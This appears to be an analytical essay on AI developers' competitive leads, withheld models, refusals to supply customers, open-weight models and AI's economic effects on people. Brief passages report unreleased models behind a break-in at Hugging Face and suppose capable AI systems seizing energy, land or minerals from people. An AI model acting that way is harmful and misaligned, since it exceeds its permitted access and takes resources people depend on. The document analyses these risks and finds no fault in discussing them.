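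The lead, measured in months, could also grow. Suppose the leader's AI is a better research assistant than its rival's, so the leader makes progress at twice the old pace and the rival at one and a half times. After a year, the leader will have made six months' more progress than its rival, measured at the old pace, even if the two started level.

### What task length leaves out

An AI that can do tasks 1.8 times as long may be worth more or less than 1.8 times as much, depending on the customer's work. A company whose jobs all take less than ten hours might gain nothing from an AI that can do 27-hour tasks instead of 15-hour ones. For a company trying to find a flaw in its software before an attacker does, a small difference in ability could be worth millions.

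METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. They are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people timed on these tasks were skilled but new to each project, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success. METR expects time horizons to vary by a factor of ten, a hundred or more across all economically valuable work.

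The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. AI systems could therefore progress much more easily from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

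Estimates of how quickly AI task lengths double are more reliable than estimates of the lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in the human times could make every task length wrong by a factor of 2.3, but it would affect the leader and its rivals alike, so the ratio between their task lengths would change little.

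A lead in task length may also be weak evidence of a lead in work that requires judgement. As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

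### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Cotra's argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the best evidence for that comes from one company. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

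Anthropic's own index of ability, the main measurement, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Readers can't judge this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

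In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works out what a doubling would imply. Overall progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, researchers must be finding better methods two to three times as fast. They also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally,

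speed = √(labour × compute for experiments),

so tripling the speed without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. Since easy ideas also run out sooner, she guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally estimate about twelve times.

The METR report sharply changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was below 4%. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

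These forecasts come from several methods, and the simpler ones give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They all depend on recent trends continuing in some form, and the group's own model had just failed to predict the acceleration. The group has no firm view yet of what went wrong.

### Reasons the acceleration might stall

The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical of a runaway intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Developers are spending ever more on chips and research to keep up the pace of progress. If that continues, a lead will be expensive to maintain, and a rival with enough money can follow.

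Naam also wrote that he saw no runaway acceleration, but he wrote this in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the METR report that nobody has yet observed a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. A company could still hit a bottleneck later, especially if it couldn't get more chips.

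Naam returned to the subject in November with data from inside OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at these companies with the length projected from test scores. For the same models, the projections were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Projecting METR's trend to September gives 26.7 hours for the best models, while Naam's figure for actual work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes.

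Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, but he can't test it because Anthropic has published much less. That objection matters more than the average pace in judging whether one developer could pull far ahead. If METR's findings about Anthropic and Naam's about OpenAI are both right, one explanation is that Anthropic has already begun to pull ahead. Another is that both companies' AI is excellent at some parts of research and poor at the rest, and METR and Naam measured different parts.

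The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI to overtake human AI researchers much as it did mathematicians, because in both fields AI can practise on problems and check its answers. His reasoning seems right for tasks like making a program run faster. It applies less clearly to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. METR's judgement tests also suggest that AI is still weak at such choices.

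The time each round of improvement takes is another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time, as it does in the equation by Aghion and colleagues, unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. The length of a round also determines how many rounds ahead a leader is. A rival three months behind has missed one round if each takes three months, but thirteen if each takes a week.

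Smith doubts that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most ways regardless. But the speed matters a great deal for the balance between developers. Three companies that reached superintelligence gradually over ten years could all be selling it at about the same time, whereas one company might reach it alone if the last stretch took three months.

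### What could keep rivals close

Rivals can make up for worse AI with more computing power. Suppose the leader's AI makes its researchers nine times as productive and a rival's makes its researchers four times as productive. If both have the same amount of compute for experiments, Cotra's formula gives the leader a speed of 3 and the rival a speed of 2. The rival could match the leader's speed with 2.25 times the leader's compute. Google, which designs its own chips, might manage that more easily than a company that has to rent them. But a leader that earned much more from customers could outbid its rivals for chips.

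Rivals can also copy the leader's methods. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that surpassed human researchers, and perhaps the trained model itself. A thief with enough chips to run the stolen model would immediately draw level with its developer.

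Copying by rivals protects customers only if it speeds up as AI progress does. If rivals always needed three months to work out what the leader had done, they would fall further behind in ability as progress accelerated. But rivals can also use AI to work this out faster, and repeating an experiment that is known to work is usually easier than finding one that does.

Rivals can distill a leader's model only if they can get its answers to train on. A developer can't easily block that access while it sells its best model to millions of customers, but blocking it is much easier if the developer keeps the model to itself. Distillation may therefore work well today but fail when a lead matters most.

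Employees who change companies bring knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed. Such moves could also matter less if AI systems ran most of the experiments, because fewer people would know the details and competitors couldn't hire the AI systems away.

These limits make it unlikely that one developer could stay years ahead at the present pace. They would do less to prevent a large lead if progress became very fast for a few months, because rivals would need longer than that to build data centres and hire people.

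### Whether open-weight models will last

Open-weight models can limit a leader's power only if developers keep publishing new ones. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever happens to Moonshot, but if the best models improve quickly, its copy will soon be far behind.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who have been renting American chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its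 major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

That would hurt its users even if each new model were as competitive on release as the last. If each one came out four months behind the best closed model, the newest Kimi would be ten months behind just before its replacement arrived with six months between releases, and sixteen months behind with a year between them. If the length of tasks that the best closed model can do doubles every 3.6 months, it could do tasks about 7 times as long as Kimi could after a ten-month gap, and about 22 times as long after a sixteen-month gap. Users could switch to another company's open-weight model in the meantime, but the rule affects other Chinese developers too.

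Licences can also make open-weight models a weaker alternative. Z.ai has separate terms for large companies that host its models for others. Most customers don't own enough chips to run a model with trillions of parameters, so they need a host. If the host has to pay the developer or ask its permission, the developer regains some of the control it gave up by publishing the model.

American open models could replace some of the Chinese ones. Thinking Machines released one with 975 billion parameters in July. Nvidia also funds open models and has a commercial reason to continue, because it sells chips to whoever runs them and would rather have many customers than a few. When a company reserves its best model for paying customers, as Meta does, the lag between that model and its open ones is partly a business decision, and the company could lengthen it at any time.

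Governments may also object to the release of open-weight models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody can recall the copies. As open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones, they protect customers better from a dominant developer, but they also give governments more reason to restrict them.

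### The lag in doublings

To tell whether Cotra is right, researchers should divide the lag in months by the doubling time. A four-month lag with a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 1.1 doublings, so the leader can do tasks about 2.2 times as long. If the doubling time and the lag both halved, that ratio would stay the same. If only the doubling time halved, the ratio would rise to about 4.7, even though a chart of the lag in months would show no change.

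On general tests, the lag of open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to Epoch AI's average of four in early 2026. Meanwhile, METR's doubling time fell slightly, from about four months to 3.6. Measured in doublings, the lag therefore grew from about 0.75 to 1.1. This fits Cotra's prediction, but the two figures come from different tests, and one new model could reverse the change.

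A steady rise through several more doublings would be strong evidence of a growing lead if it appeared on private tests and among the three leading companies as well as open-weight models. If the number of doublings stayed flat even after AI had taken over most AI research, copying and competition for chips would probably be enough to keep rivals close. Researchers would need to include unreleased models, since a company could be far ahead internally while its public models looked no better than anyone else's.

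## Whether developers would keep their best models and results to themselves

A developer that pulls ahead doesn't have to share its advantage. Suppose its newest model is unusually good at designing medicines. The developer could sell access to the model, and dozens of drug companies would use it on whatever diseases they chose. It could sell only a product that relies on the model, such as a program that proposes molecules for a few common diseases. Or it could use the model privately and sell only the finished medicines. A patient might get the same pill in any case, but if the developer kept the model private, it alone would decide which diseases to work on.

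### When keeping a model pays

So far, developers have mostly sold access to their models by the token. In July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued against assuming this will continue, because the most profitable choice depends on how far ahead the developer is.

If one or two developers are far ahead, they can sell access at a high markup. If several are equally advanced, competition drives down the price of access, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products or owns the compute that runs them. Big Technology placed OpenAI and Anthropic between these two cases, with a narrow lead. A developer in that position might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't build with older models.

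A developer with a narrow lead earns little from selling access to its model because a close rival limits the price, as in the earlier example of contract checks. The same lead would not obviously be worth more in the developer's own products. If a slightly better model would win customers for the developer's contract software, it would also win them for another software company, which should be willing to pay for it. That company might even pay a high price to avoid being the only one without it.

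Keeping a result private has a clearer advantage when the result loses its value once others have it. Suppose a developer's model shows that a share trading at $50 is worth $52. An investor who alone knows this could buy a million shares and make up to $2 million. If a hundred investors know it, they bid the price up to $52 almost at once and make very little. The developer therefore couldn't sell the insight widely for anything like $2 million. A correct medical diagnosis, by contrast, is worth just as much to a clinic when other clinics also get their diagnoses right.

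AI research may be more like share trading. A developer gains less from having an excellent AI researcher if its rivals can rent the same one.

### Why developers might go on selling

Big Technology admits that withholding the best models would probably eliminate much of a developer's revenue from selling access. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, and selling access to its new model would bring in $1 billion a month more than selling access to the old one. Keeping the new model private for those six months would cost $6 billion, so the products the developer built with it would have to earn at least $6 billion more than they would if access were sold. Many products take longer than six months to build and sell, and by then a rival's model might be just as good. Anthropic would find it especially hard to give up sales because it has made enormous commitments to buy compute.

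Developers may have another reason to sell access to their models: it lets them earn something from thousands of businesses they couldn't run themselves. Hospitals, insurers and builders have licences, records and loyal customers that developers lack. Similarly, the owner of a shopping centre could run every shop but usually rents out the units. A baker knows more about bread than the owner does, and the owner can take part of her profit as rent without learning to bake.

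This reason would weaken if AI could supply the know-how. A superintelligent model might run the bakery better than the baker. Her remaining advantages would be her oven, her lease and her regular customers, and the developer could buy the oven and the lease.

Cotra thinks a company with a long lead might keep its most advanced AI from everyone, including the government, whereas Big Technology expects a long lead to have the opposite effect. Big Technology is discussing models that still need good products around them, while Cotra is thinking of AI that could do the work of a huge superintelligent staff. A developer with AI like that might gain more money or power by using it than by selling access to it.

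Altman rejected the idea of withholding models in an interview the same week as Big Technology's article. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "terrifying". His position fits his plan to make money by selling tokens, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to sharing its models if that plan becomes unprofitable.

### Holding models back for safety

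Developers may also withhold a model because they think it is dangerous. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, draws on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and some people have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

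Neither company told Mills that it had adopted such a policy. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Mills also reports a possible compromise in which the companies would keep the models but share some of the benefit with outsiders through products for business, science and mathematics. Big Technology describes a very similar strategy for a developer with a narrow lead. A developer could adopt this arrangement out of caution or for profit, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

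Customers would lose a lot under this arrangement. A company with access to a model can ask it anything, build on the answers and compare them with those of a rival model, while a company that buys only a product gets just the uses the developer thought of. Businesses can't become dependent on a model they can't access, but they could still lose customers to the developer that has it.

Developers already use their best models privately to some extent. Anthropic and OpenAI obtained their most famous mathematical results of 2026 with unreleased models. Every developer also has to run a new model for a while before selling it, if only to test it. The important questions are therefore how long this period lasts and what the developer does with the model during it.

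### Customers that developers have refused

Developers that sell access can still choose whom to serve. Brookings quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers from using its models to "build a competing product or service". Google and OpenAI have narrower bans on developing competing models.

Anthropic's wording could cover ordinary applications, and it covers more of them each time the company enters a new market. In February 2026, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialist services to those professions, fell significantly. If a developer's AI could do every job, almost any customer's product would compete with it.

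The first well-known refusal to supply models involved Windsurf, a startup whose popular coding tool ran on Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to some of its models. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships", and Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that quotes both explanations, points out that Anthropic had another incentive because it sold its own coding tool, Claude Code.

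Some frustrated users left Windsurf. OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders. Cognition, which makes a competing tool, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's.

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped Elon Musk's company xAI from using Claude through Cursor, a coding tool. According to Brookings, xAI had been using Cursor to help train and test its own model, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was Anthropic's customer, so a company can lose access to a model even if it has no contract with the developer.

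SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would give it no new ones before then. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also had to decide quickly, because its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership.

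OpenAI did not cut Cursor off from its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and reached a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the entire GPT-6 family. The agreement also addresses OpenAI's stated concern by strengthening the protections on how people can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models may have helped it get those terms.

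### How much the refusals hurt

All of these customers had alternatives. OpenAI and xAI had their own models. Cursor had offered Grok 4.5 since July, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor's users could also have bought access from OpenAI directly and connected it to the tool. Brookings notes that in early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had coding models of about the same quality, so a toolmaker that lost one supplier could move to another.

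But all three sell coding tools, so they might all refuse the same challenger. The challenger would then need an open-weight model. Brookings considers Chinese models such as GLM-5 good enough for this, and they cost much less.

Switching also takes time, which a startup may not have. Ramzanali and Rajan warn of a "serial monopoly", in which the lead passes from one developer to another every few months and each has a monopolist's power while it is ahead. If a startup's customers insist on the best coding model, four months without it could ruin the business, even if a rival developer then catches up. Many startups face this risk. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a programme for new startups, had built their businesses around AI, and that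 nearly all of these relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for their models.

These cases are weak evidence about what would happen to everyone else. The developers refused other AI companies and toolmakers linked to those companies, and had commercial reasons to do so. A developer has no such reason to refuse a dentist or a school, unless it starts running dental practices or schools itself.

### Who owns what an AI discovers

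A developer that keeps its model private can still share what the model finds, as OpenAI did with its mathematical proofs. Publishing them cost OpenAI little, since nobody can charge people for using a theorem, and the publicity helps sell its models.

Developers are less open about discoveries that would help their competitors, as Anthropic showed when it redacted METR's report on its research.

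A new drug is worth much more to its owner than a theorem is. Rivals can often analyse a pill to find out what is in it, so the inventor usually needs a patent to prevent copying. A patent typically lasts twenty years from the application, and until it expires, the owner can set the price or refuse to sell.

Secrecy works better for a method that customers never see. If an AI found a cheaper way to make fertiliser, its developer could sell the fertiliser for decades without revealing the method. US courts accept only people as inventors, so if an AI designed something with no real human contribution, its developer might have to keep the design secret even if it preferred a patent.

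Developers can also take a share of discoveries they make with or for other companies. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, signed research agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drugmakers agreed to pay $82.5 million up front and up to almost $3 billion more if the work succeeds. Isomorphic does much of the design work itself, so it resembles a research partner more than a company that sells access to a model.

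A developer that sells access could ask for something similar. Suppose it lets a small drug company use its model for free in exchange for 5% of the sales of any resulting drug. Most candidate drugs fail, and the company would owe nothing for those. If one succeeded and sold $2 billion a year, the developer would receive $100 million a year.

The drug company might welcome this, because the developer would share the risk. If not, it could use a supplier that charged a flat fee. But if only one model could do the work, the developer could demand the 5% on top of the full price. People might then depend on the developer for the drug as well as for the AI, even though another company sold it.

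Ordinary users already give up some rights over their work. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) warns that providers' broad, royalty-free licences threaten authors' ability to exercise copyright in their original works. Such a licence lets a provider use the work without paying, but gives it no claim on what the author earns from it. The study also finds that providers' terms restrict users' access to courts and sharply limit the money they can recover, so a user who thought a provider had misused her design would have little chance of compensation.

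### A ban on favouring some customers

A developer can favour some customers without cutting others off, by giving them lower prices, quicker answers or earlier access to new models. OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in Harvey, which sells legal software that runs on OpenAI's models among others, so OpenAI gains if Harvey beats other legal startups. Ramzanali and Rajan offer this as an example of a conflict of interest and don't claim that OpenAI has acted on it. They also cite a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for advanced chips to serve its partner, an AI developer.

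One proposed law would forbid developers from discriminating unreasonably between customers in similar positions. Developers could still charge more for faster service, and they could refuse to serve people who use models for fraud or attacks, or companies controlled by foreign adversaries. They couldn't charge customers for switching to another model, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with it. English courts have imposed a comparable duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, and American regulators later imposed one on telephone companies.

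The draft law counts a developer's own products as customers and requires the developer to offer the available versions of its models fairly. If Anthropic ran Claude Code on a better model than it sold to rival toolmakers, it might be breaking the law. The draft would restrict the strategy that Big Technology describes for a developer with a narrow lead.

Courts would have to decide many difficult cases. Ramzanali and Rajan believe the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a company about to join its main rival wasn't in a similar position to its other customers. OpenAI could argue that it had good reason to distrust Musk's companies, given their record.

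The rule could also reduce competition in the long run. If a developer had to supply companies trying to overtake it, it would earn less from each new model and might invest less in the next. Customers who rely on close rivals to keep prices down would then suffer.

Existing US antitrust law offers little help to customers a developer refuses to serve. Brookings explains that, under a Supreme Court decision, even a monopolist doesn't necessarily break the law by refusing to deal with a competitor. None of the three leading developers is a monopolist. Menlo Ventures estimated that the top developer received 40% of business spending on models in 2025.

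Congress could pass a law requiring developers to treat customers equally, which Ramzanali and Rajan consider the most direct solution. Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to act in the current political climate. The FTC could write a rule under existing powers, but companies would almost certainly challenge it in court. Judges could order equal treatment in individual antitrust cases, but this would be slow and cover one developer at a time. Developers could also promise equal treatment, though they have little reason to keep such promises without pressure from governments.

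European law is closer to what the two researchers want. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest online platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler write that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

### A duty to sell

A ban on discrimination might not help if a developer kept its best model off the market and used it only for its own research. To address this, Cotra proposes requiring companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. No company could then have exclusive use of a superhuman workforce for long, and customers would have some idea of how capable each company's AI was.

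The rule would have to cover price, capacity and timing. A developer could technically put a model on sale but charge a million dollars a question, or set aside only enough chips to serve a handful of customers. It could also use the model for three months before selling it. If progress were fast enough, its newest internal model might by then be far better than the one it had just put on sale.

The safety reasons for holding models back are harder to deal with. A model that finds software flaws may do little harm if fifty security researchers use it but a great deal if fifty million people can. Selling it would also let rivals train their own models on its answers, which could lead to the closer race that Cotra herself considers dangerous.

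A developer could also comply by not using the dangerous model at all. This makes sense if the danger comes from the AI itself rather than from customers who misuse it. Unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, so keeping a model away from customers doesn't protect outsiders from it. Cotra's rule would prevent a company from deciding that a model was too dangerous for anyone else but safe enough for its own business.

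Developers would still need to run dangerous models to learn how to control them, so the rule would have to allow tests while forbidding ordinary use. Inspectors might struggle to tell the two apart, because an AI that spends a week writing software for a safety test also produces a week's worth of software.

Developers could compromise by selling only to vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Hospitals, universities and cybersecurity companies could then use a powerful model. But a developer could leave out its competitors when choosing customers, and a government could leave out foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026.

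## Whether people could manage without the AI suppliers

A developer that keeps its best model to itself doesn't take away anything people already had. If AI companies traded only with one another, the bakers, nurses and builders they ignored could keep producing for each other as they do today, and would be no worse off than if nobody had invented AI. Restrepo relies on this idea when he imagines a region without AGI to show that average pay wouldn't fall.

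The objection would weaken the claim that people must get what they need from AI, but only if the old economy is still available when they need it, with enough land, skills and security to run it.

### Money that never comes back

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, arguing that people might do better not to buy from a superintelligence even if it is willing to sell. In their model, an "agent" can be a person, an AI or a whole country. Each round, every agent spends a fixed share of its money on its own products and the rest on other agents' products, and the total amount of money never changes. Each agent tries to get the most benefit per round in the long run, which depends on what each dollar buys and how many dollars it still has.

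Suppose a village spends 10% of its remaining money each round on services from an AI company that buys nothing from the village. However good the services are, the village will have about 35% of its original money left after ten rounds and about 0.5% after fifty.

If the company buys something in return, trade can pay, but only if the company's products give the village at least twice as much benefit per dollar as its own. A dollar that villagers spend on each other is available again in the next round. A dollar they spend on the company is away for at least one round, so in two rounds they can use it twice at home or once on the company's products. If the company spends only half its money in the village, the dollar is away for two rounds on average, and the company's products have to be three times as good. In general, the village loses by buying unless

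b/a ≥ 1 + 1/q,

where a is the benefit per dollar from its own products, b is the benefit per dollar from the company's, and q is the share of the company's money that it spends in the village.

For example, suppose that A gets a benefit of 1 per dollar it spends on its own goods and 3 per dollar it spends on B's, while B gets 1 from its own goods and 4 from A's. There are three outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own spending. The table assumes that $100 is in circulation and that each side starts with half.

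| Outcome | Share A spends on B | Share B spends on A | Money held by A and B | Benefit per round to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | None | None | $50 and $50 | 50 and 50 |
| Partial trade | One third | One half | $60 and $40 | 100 and 100 |
| Full trade | All | All | $50 and $50 | 150 and 200 |

Partial trade is unstable. If B spent slightly less than half its money on A, A would do best to buy nothing from B, and if B spent slightly more than half, A would do best to spend everything on B. No trade is much more stable, because a side that starts buying while the other buys nothing back eventually loses all its money. Two economies could therefore remain without trade even though both would gain a lot from trading.

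Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person. The AI agents do best to buy only from themselves and each other. Since money spent on the AI agents never returns to the people, the people also do best to trade only among themselves. The superintelligence neither contributes to them nor harms them, and its lack of contribution explains the paper's title.

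### Whether lower prices would restart trade

This result assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of benefit, so sellers can't win customers by cutting their prices. But suppose an AI's owner gets 4 units of benefit per dollar from machines and 1 from a carpenter who charges $40 an hour. If the carpenter cuts her rate to $9, the owner gets more than 4 units per dollar from her and has a reason to hire her.

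Something similar could happen if the people had their own currency. If AI companies sold them services and bought nothing, the companies would pile up money they had no use for. The currency would lose value until the companies found human products cheap enough to buy or people could no longer afford the AI. So the result that there is no trade probably wouldn't hold if prices were flexible. Flexible prices wouldn't guarantee the carpenter a living, though, since the owner might hire her only at a rate below subsistence.

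The model also assumes that the hundredth dose of a medicine is worth as much as the first, and it counts only the long run. But a patient who will die without an antibiotic should buy it, even if the money never comes back. Less urgent purchases can make sense too. If villagers value each year's benefits 5% less than the previous year's, a dollar they can spend at home every year is worth 20 times what it buys in one year. They should therefore buy an AI product that is more than 20 times as good as the local one, even if the dollar never comes back. Cai and colleagues leave this kind of impatience, different types of product, and a growing money supply to future work.

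The other assumption is that agents never change how they divide their spending. Real villagers would notice their money running out, but each could sensibly keep buying from the AI company even as the village as a whole went broke. In a village of a thousand people, a buyer gets the whole benefit of her purchase, while the loss of her money is spread over all the village's shops. To stay out of the AI economy, the village would probably need a tariff or a ban, and would have to enforce it against its own members.

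### Land, energy and spare parts

The model by Cai and colleagues leaves out land and energy, but AI owners might want people's land even if they didn't want their work. The horses in Smith's example lost the land that fed them in this way. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 4.1 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), while the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million. The cropland that fed the country's horses and mules shrank from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

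Unlike horses, people can own land. Suppose a field earns $200 a year from wheat, and a company would pay $2,000 a year to cover it with solar panels for a data centre. A farmer who owns the field can take the money or keep growing wheat. A tenant farmer would lose the field, and if many fields were converted this way, people in cities would pay more for bread. An economy without AI would therefore be possible mainly for groups that owned enough land to feed themselves. Even they might have to sell some of it if the government taxed land at its market value.

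Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which people and AI systems that control their own income build up machines side by side. As long as the AI systems respect property rights, the human economy can continue, though as a shrinking share of the whole. But the two economies might conflict over energy, land or minerals, and sufficiently capable AI systems might then seize them.

One proposal would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total number of robots and the amount of compute. Everyone else could then keep their land without having to cut themselves off. But countries would have to agree on the cap, and any that ignored it could grow much faster than the rest.

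Owning land isn't enough either, because farmers also need fertiliser, pumps and vaccines. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on if human customers accounted for very little of total spending. Restrepo assumes that 1% of the workforce could produce 1% of everything. That might be roughly true of a large country, but not of a town, because a tractor factory can't be scaled down to one hundredth of its size.

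### Skills that people stop using

People who left the AI economy would also have to remember how to do the work. The most discussed evidence that AI erodes skills comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

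There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure also didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

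A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
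|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the trial's margin of error allows for a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, while the Polish study estimated a 31% drop in the odds of finding an adenoma. But the AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

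Experiments on simpler tasks have found losses in unaided performance within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, online participants did 11 fraction problems, some of them with help from GPT-5, which had the answers. The researchers removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it solved 71% of those three, and the others solved 77%. An earlier experiment had found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rule for excluding weak participants probably let more of them through in the AI group.

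About six in ten people in the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this subgroup solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each approach. They also earned the same however many problems they solved, so some may not have bothered to try because they were annoyed at losing the AI.

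In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost less, and that those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. If the same holds at work, the competition that protects customers from high prices could also make it harder for them to manage without AI suppliers.

These experiments weren't about people at their jobs, and the doctors had all learned colonoscopy before the studies began. A greater danger may be that the next generation never learns the skills. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study of 52 novice software engineers in which those with access to AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, without working significantly faster. Rebuilding a profession after its teachers had retired and its training schools had closed would take far longer than retraining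 a doctor who is out of practice.

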